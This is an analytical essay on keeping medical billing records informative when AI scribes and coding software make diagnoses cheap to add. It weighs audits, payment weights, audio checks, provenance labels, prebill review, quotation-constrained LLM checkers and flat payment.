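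Like a cover letter, a medical note may still have conveyed something through the effort it took to write. When doctors had to type every problem themselves, they had a reason to leave out the trivial ones, so a problem's presence in the note suggested that the doctor thought it mattered. An AI scribe can include a passing remark without extra work for the doctor, so the next doctor loses that clue even if every word of the note is true. None of the scribe studies measured how much readers had relied on this clue.

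An insurer that distrusts AI-assisted notes in general may discount accurate ones, much as employers seem to have discounted letters that workers wrote themselves. Employers also relied more on reputation, which resembles Cigna's use of doctors' billing histories to decide whose claims to reduce.

But employers can ignore letters, and an ignored letter doesn't help its writer. Medicare doesn't automatically pay less for a code that has become unreliable, so hospitals still gain by adding it.

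An insurer may receive thousands of claims from the same hospital, so it can learn from audits how far to trust that hospital's codes. Employers on Freelancer.com mostly lacked this advantage, because more than 99.9 percent of applications came from workers they had never hired.

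## What can keep a contested record informative?

An insurer that handles thousands of claims from one hospital can check some of them, and the prospect of a check may deter false entries in the rest. Suppose a false complication adds $3,000 to the payment for a stay and costs nothing to record. Adding it loses the hospital money on average if the chance of detection times the sum of the repayment and any penalty exceeds $3,000, as in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's auditing model.

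| Consequence of detection | Full loss | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment only | $3,000 | Impossible (over 100%) |
| Repayment and a $3,000 penalty | $6,000 | Over 50% |
| Repayment and a $9,000 penalty | $12,000 | Over 25% |

A hospital that only has to repay the money when caught loses nothing by submitting a false code. If audits are rare, the penalty has to be very large to deter it. If an insurer audits 4 percent of stays at random and catches every false code in them, a hospital that is caught must lose more than $75,000 in total.

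### Medicare's recovery audits

Medicare hires private firms to review old hospital claims and pays them 9 to 12.5 percent of the money they reclaim. In 2011 Medicare let them start reclaiming payments for unnecessary hospital stays. Some firms audited much more than others, so Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, compared neighboring hospitals on either side of the borders between the firms' regions. When the audited share of admissions rose by one percentage point, hospitals cut their admissions by about 2 percent. Shi estimates that every dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. About 90 percent of the savings came from stays that hospitals no longer billed, and the rest came from reclaimed payments.

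This is surprising, because the firms audited only 4 percent of admissions at the program's peak and hospitals paid no penalty beyond the repayment. One likely reason is that an unnecessary stay costs money to provide. If a stay pays $10,000 and costs the hospital $7,000, the hospital gains $3,000 by admitting the patient but must return the full $10,000 if an auditor reclaims the payment. A 30 percent chance of detection is therefore enough to cancel the expected gain. The firms also used software to flag doubtful claims, so the risk for a questionable stay was well above the average.

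A hospital spends almost nothing to add a false code to a stay that happened anyway, so repayment takes back only what it gained. Shi's results are therefore strong evidence that audits can change what hospitals do, but weaker evidence that audits would deter false codes.

The audits also cost hospitals $178 to $218 in administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this was a one-time cost in 2011, and part of it paid for software that compares a patient's record with insurers' rules while the doctor decides whether to admit. Such software can prevent needless admissions, but it can also show a hospital which words a note needs to pass review.

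Shi measured spending, not the accuracy of records, but the auditors did find errors in both directions. In their manual reviews in 2011, they found overpayments by Medicare in 37 percent of cases, underpayments in 6 percent, and no error in 57 percent. Correcting underpayments matters for the accuracy of records because a hospital that fears only accusations of overbilling may leave out real illnesses.

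### Audits of Medicare Advantage plans

Medicare also audits the diagnoses that private plans submit for their members' risk scores, to find those that the medical records don't support. These audits are a stronger deterrent if CMS can extrapolate from a sample. Suppose CMS checks 200 of a plan's 50,000 members and finds an average overpayment of $300. It can reclaim $60,000 from the sampled members alone, or $15 million if it applies the average to the whole plan. Without extrapolation, a false diagnosis costs the plan money only if the patient is among the 0.4 percent sampled. The plan can expect to repay roughly what it gained if CMS does extrapolate, which removes the profit but adds no penalty.

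A 2023 rule allowed extrapolation, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down in September 2025. According to the actuarial firm Milliman, a critical part of the insurer Humana's complaint was that the rule dropped an allowance for errors in traditional Medicare's own data. There is a reasonable case for such an allowance, because CMS sets the value of each diagnosis using traditional Medicare claims, where some diagnoses are also unsupported. Suppose an illness costs $1,000 a year to treat, but 10 of every 100 traditional Medicare patients with the code don't have it. CMS would then value the code at $900. A plan with the same error rate would receive $90,000 for 100 codes, which exactly covers its 90 real cases, and an audit that took back $9,000 would leave it short. But a plan with 30 false codes would also receive $90,000, for only 70 real cases, so the allowance is justified only for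 errors up to the rate in traditional Medicare.

The judge did not settle that question. *CMS Appeals Humana v. Becerra*, by the law firm Crowell, explains that CMS lost because it had changed its reasons for dropping the allowance without giving the industry a proper chance to comment. The government appealed, and both sides had filed their briefs by the end of May 2026, according to Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al*.

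CMS has continued the audits and plans to cover every contract every year, though Mintz (2025), another law firm, points out that this may not be worth the cost if CMS can't extrapolate. In March 2026, CMS gave plans until August 28 to submit records for their 2020 payments but had not decided whether to extrapolate, according to Mondaq's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026). On November 16, it proposed new audit rules that it estimates could collect about $9 billion for each payment year. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports that the public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the rules are not yet in force.

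Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* that the same proposal would make it easier for CMS to bar providers suspected of fraud from Medicare. Losing the right to bill Medicare is far worse than one repayment, so even rare detection could deter fraud. The threat of being barred would also frighten honest providers whose records an auditor might misread.

These audits are slow. In early 2026 CMS still expected to collect "soon" on audits of payments from 2011 to 2013, Healthcare Dive reported. In September 2026 the inspector general published audits of one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan, and found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years, beginning with 2020 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). An error rate from 2020 is a poor guide to the accuracy of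 codes that plans now find with newer software.

Faster audits would still check codes against charts that AI may have drafted, so they would miss a false diagnosis that appears in both. Insurers may already be seeing a related effect. The consultants Lu, Winter and colleagues report in *Payers, Providers Can Curb The AI Arms Race In Revenue Cycle* that some insurers now recover less from reviewing claims, and attribute this to better coding, though better-worded notes would have the same effect.

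### Giving the record less weight

A reader can also reduce false entries by paying less for them. In the linear model of writers who exaggerate, b is the weight that the reader gives to reports and s is the variance of gaming ability. If the reader corrects for average inflation, its mean squared error is

(1 − b)² + sb⁴

The first term is the error from responding too weakly to true differences between writers. The second is the error from responding to differences in gaming ability. The table shows the results for s = 1 after writers have adapted to each weight.

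| Weight | Reader's error | Share of true variation that reports explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 92% |
| 0.59 | 0.289 | 74% |
| 0.68 (equilibrium) | 0.318 | 68% |
| 0.74 | 0.37 | 65% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

At equilibrium the reader makes the best use of the reports, so giving them slightly less weight would barely increase its error if they stayed the same. But the lower weight reduces exaggeration, which improves the reports. Frankel and Kartik prove that the reader therefore does best by committing to a weight below the equilibrium weight. Here the best weight is 0.59, which reduces the error by about 9 percent. Other readers, such as the patient's next doctor, also benefit, because the reports explain 74 percent of the true variation instead of 68 percent.

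The right discount is fairly small. If gaming ability is unrelated to true value, the best weight is at least 79 percent of the equilibrium weight, however easy gaming becomes. If the weight were much lower, the reports would be excellent, but the reader would make too little use of them.

The commitment is hard to keep because the best weight for the improved reports is 0.74. A reader that switches to this weight cuts its error to 0.26 for one round, but the writers then exaggerate more and the error rises to 0.37, which is higher than in equilibrium.

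Competition makes the commitment even harder. Frankel and Kartik give the example of a bank that puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals by deliberately underusing credit data. A private insurer has a similar problem, because a hospital that bills many insurers won't change its notes much if one of them pays less for complications. That insurer would be ignoring useful information and getting little benefit in return.

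Medicare is in a better position, because it pays for so many patients and publishes its weights in advance. CMS has already given up some information this way by assigning every diabetes category the same value in the risk score, which removed the reward for recording complicated diabetes instead of plain diabetes. That distinction could now become a better guide to patients' health, but the change underpays plans whose members really do have more complications. CMS phased in its revised formula from 2024, as RISE's *What you need to know about proposed changes* describes. But the law requires CMS to update its payment rates every year, according to CMS's *2026 Medicare Advantage and Part D Advance Notice Fact Sheet* (2025), and it regularly makes technical changes at the same time. It could use any of these updates to restore a weight once the data look reliable again.

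### Diagnoses without a visit

In January 2026, CMS also proposed excluding diagnoses from "unlinked chart review records" from risk scores, starting in 2027. These are diagnoses that a plan found in a chart but did not connect to a particular visit (Becker's, *CMS proposes nearly flat Medicare Advantage payments for 2027*). CMS's actuaries expected the change to save more than $7 billion in 2027, according to Healthcare Dive. The agency set April 6, 2026, as the deadline for its final decision (CMS, 2026).

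Such a rule is easy to enforce, since software can check whether a diagnosis has a visit attached. But it excludes true diagnoses as well as false ones. If a fifth of the excluded diagnoses were false, the government would stop paying for four real illnesses for every false one. That loss may be acceptable for payment, because an illness that needed no care in a year probably cost little that year. It matters more to doctors and researchers, because plans would have less reason to look for neglected illnesses.

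Plans also have an obvious way around the rule. A plan that finds an old diagnosis in a chart can ask the member's doctor to bring it up at the next appointment, or send someone to the member's home to record it there. The diagnosis is then linked to a visit, but whether the record improves depends on whether the doctor examines the patient again or only repeats the old entry.

### Comparing the note with the conversation

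An auditor who suspects that an AI scribe has added something to a note needs evidence from outside the note. Dai and colleagues suggest random audits that compare the audio of a visit with the signed note, to detect drift toward "chart-stuffing".

Such an audit need not be expensive. A clinic with 20,000 visits a year could check 100 of them, which would take 25 hours of listening if visits last 15 minutes. If a tenth of all notes contained an unsupported diagnosis, the audit would find about 10 such notes, and its estimate of the rate would have a margin of error of six percentage points. That is precise enough to notice a large change after a software update, but not to judge individual doctors. The clinic would also have to keep the recordings for a while, which puts patients' privacy at risk. Some scribes don't store recordings at all.

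An audio recording can prove that a diagnosis never came up, but not that the patient has the condition. A doctor who wants a diagnosis in the note can say it aloud. The patient would hear it and could object, which gives some protection against an invented illness but less against an exaggerated one. Clinics that audit only themselves may also prefer not to learn about errors that increase their revenue. Dai and colleagues report no trial of the idea.

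### Requiring a measurement

An insurer could instead pay for a code only if the record contains a particular measurement, such as a hemoglobin result below a fixed level for anemia. The code would then mean the same thing at every hospital and couldn't drift toward milder cases the way kidney failure codes did in Boston. But this works only for conditions with a good test, and it excludes patients who have the condition but narrowly miss the cutoff.

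Hospitals could respond by testing more. If a borderline patient has a 10 percent chance of crossing the limit on any one test because of ordinary variation, the chance of crossing it at least once in five independent tests is 41 percent. The insurer could count only the first test, or ask for the measured values. A reader learns more from a hemoglobin of 9.6 than from a code for anemia, and can still use the value if they prefer a different limit.

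Whoever sets the limit has power over payment. In a March letter to CMS, the American Hospital Association (2026) complains that many Medicare Advantage plans use stricter criteria than traditional Medicare and no longer cover early treatment for sepsis. The hospitals it represents want to be paid for that treatment, but insurers have just as strong an interest in a strict definition. In the same letter, the association supports requiring hospitals' own coding tools to identify the source of each recommendation and keep the clinical evidence behind it.

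### Labels for AI-drafted text

Dai and colleagues also propose that policymakers or large health systems require disclosure of AI-drafted content. A label could help a doctor recognize when several notes only repeat one earlier remark.

Readers would soon learn little from a label that marks a whole note as AI-drafted, because nearly every note would carry it. The label also wouldn't distinguish a draft the doctor corrected line by line from one the doctor signed unread. Readers would learn more if each statement had a label linking it to its origin, such as the patient's words, a laboratory result or an older note. An insurer might still treat these labels as a reason to doubt accurate notes, and doctors could respond by retyping AI text to remove the labels.

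### A check before the bill goes out

Smith and Judeh propose that hospitals review AI-shaped records after coding and before submitting the claim, under rules they call a "prebill control plane". Doctors would decide how much evidence a diagnosis needs, reviewers would see the source of each statement, and the hospital would record every change to the AI model or its instructions. The hospital would also keep the AI drafts and the doctors' edits, so an auditor could tell who added what.

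This timing helps because the record is almost complete, but staff can still find the original evidence and correct the claim. In Smith and Judeh's invented case of the woman with a blood clot in her lung, a reviewer could recover the oxygen readings and the mention of her long flight, which the AI summary had left out.

To measure errors, reviewers would sort a sample of statements into supported, unsupported and indeterminate. The error rate is the share of unsupported statements among those that are either supported or unsupported. With 170 supported, 10 unsupported and 20 indeterminate statements, it is 5.6 percent. If reviewers call five of the unsupported statements indeterminate, the rate drops to 2.9 percent although the record is no better, so a hospital should report the indeterminate share alongside the error rate.

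Smith and Judeh have not tested the proposal, and they leave open whether it would save more than it costs. Smith works for Accuity, a hospital documentation company. Smith and Judeh suggest judging a pilot by whether reviewers ask doctors more justified questions before billing and whether insurers later refuse or correct fewer claims. Both could happen while accuracy got worse, if the questions mostly led doctors to add diagnoses and the notes became more persuasive. A better test would count how many corrections raised the bill and how many lowered it. The hospital has a reason to look harder for omissions than for unsupported diagnoses, because restoring the severity of the blood clot could bring it money, while removing an unsupported diagnosis would usually cost it money.

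### Decisions that must quote the record

Insurers' entries could face a similar requirement. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, by Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), describes a billing checker that has to quote the notes. Ordinary software first applies the fixed rules, such as the maximum number of times a doctor can bill a service. A language model then assesses whether the notes support each item, contradict it or lack required information. A finding of support or contradiction must include a passage that appears word for word in the notes. Otherwise, the system discards the finding and abstains on that item.

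Hölter and colleagues tried this on 36 invented cases with an invented fee catalog, using four fairly small models. They compared it with giving each model the whole case and catalog in a single request.

| Model | Correct cases, with quotation rule | Correct cases, single request | Bad claims accepted, with quotation rule | Bad claims accepted, single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
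| MedGemma (27B) | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

Across the four models, the full system got fewer cases right (111 of 144, compared with 118) but accepted fewer bad claims (6, compared with 16). Nearly all of the drop in accepted bad claims came from one model. The system sometimes threw out a correct judgment because the model hadn't supplied a valid quotation. Telling the models exactly what the notes had to contain was simpler and helped more consistently. When Hölter and colleagues did this, all four models became better at noticing missing information.

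Each model ran only once, and no insurer or hospital took part, so the experiment doesn't show how the system would perform on real claims. Stronger models would probably make fewer quotation errors.

Later readers would benefit most from a reason attached to each decision, which would help them tell whether a reversal was based on new evidence or corrected a mistake. An insurer that cuts payments without opening the notes, as Cigna did under its R49 policy, could not meet a requirement to give such reasons.

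Both sides could still exploit it. A quotation shows that the words are in the notes, but they may be false or irrelevant, and a hospital's AI can write notes designed to be quoted. An insurer could quote a sentence that favors refusal and ignore the next one. If the insurer doesn't have to pay until its system reaches a decision, it also saves money whenever the system abstains. Sending abstentions to a human reviewer within a fixed time would weaken the incentive to abstain.

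### Shared criteria

Insurers could also reduce the need for tailored paperwork by agreeing on what they ask for. Lu and colleagues recommend simpler policies where insurers and providers disagree little, and the American Hospital Association wants insurers to use clear public criteria. Dai and colleagues propose making the criteria for downcoding public and open to appeal. Small hospitals would then need less help learning the rules.

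A public criterion also shows everyone where the boundary is. In 2013 Medicare introduced the Two Midnights rule, which stopped the recovery auditors from questioning the need for a stay if the patient was in the hospital for two midnights. A patient who leaves at 9 a.m. on Wednesday passes the test if they arrived 34 hours earlier, at 11 p.m. on Monday, but fails it if they arrived 32 hours earlier, at 1 a.m. on Tuesday.

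Shi found in Florida emergency department records that hospitals became less likely to admit people who arrived after midnight. For moderately ill patients, the chance of admission fell by up to 25 percent. Those who arrived after midnight were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, so the change doesn't seem to have harmed them. But whether a patient was recorded as an inpatient now depended partly on when they arrived, and a researcher comparing admissions as a sign of illness would have to know that.

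Readers can also evade a shared criterion. The American Hospital Association says some Medicare Advantage plans treat whether a stay met the Two Midnights rule as a contractual payment dispute, which takes it out of the normal appeals process. Someone other than the insurer therefore needs to decide when a shared criterion applies.

### Paying less by the record

An extreme remedy, shown in the top row of the table of weights, is to make payment independent of the reports. Nobody then exaggerates and the reports are perfectly accurate, but the payer's error is as large as if it had no reports. Lu and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which insurers and providers agree on payment methods that don't require them to settle the details of every claim. A fixed monthly payment per patient would do this, as would a single price for pneumonia regardless of complications. Both would also save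 much of the cost of writing and reading claims.

Paying the same amount for every patient creates a problem because patients' needs differ. Suppose an insurer pays a clinic $1,000 a month for every patient, while healthy patients cost $600 and sick ones cost $2,000. The clinic makes $400 on each healthy patient and loses $1,000 on each sick one. It no longer gains by exaggerating illness in the codes, but it now gains by avoiding sick people or giving them less care.

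Flat payment can also leave the record less complete, as in traditional Medicare, where doctors gain little by listing diagnoses. An insurer could pay a separate fee for complete records, the same for healthy and sick patients. It would then have to check that the records are complete, and a clinic could pass a careless check with long notes that contain little information.

Payment could instead depend on facts that neither side records. The index that Wennberg, Sharp and colleagues built from hip fractures, strokes and health surveys explained regional death rates far better than Medicare's risk score. If Medicare used such an index to set how much it pays in each region, heavier coding would not change the amount. But a regional index can't distinguish between patients, so a plan could still profit by attracting the healthiest people in each region.
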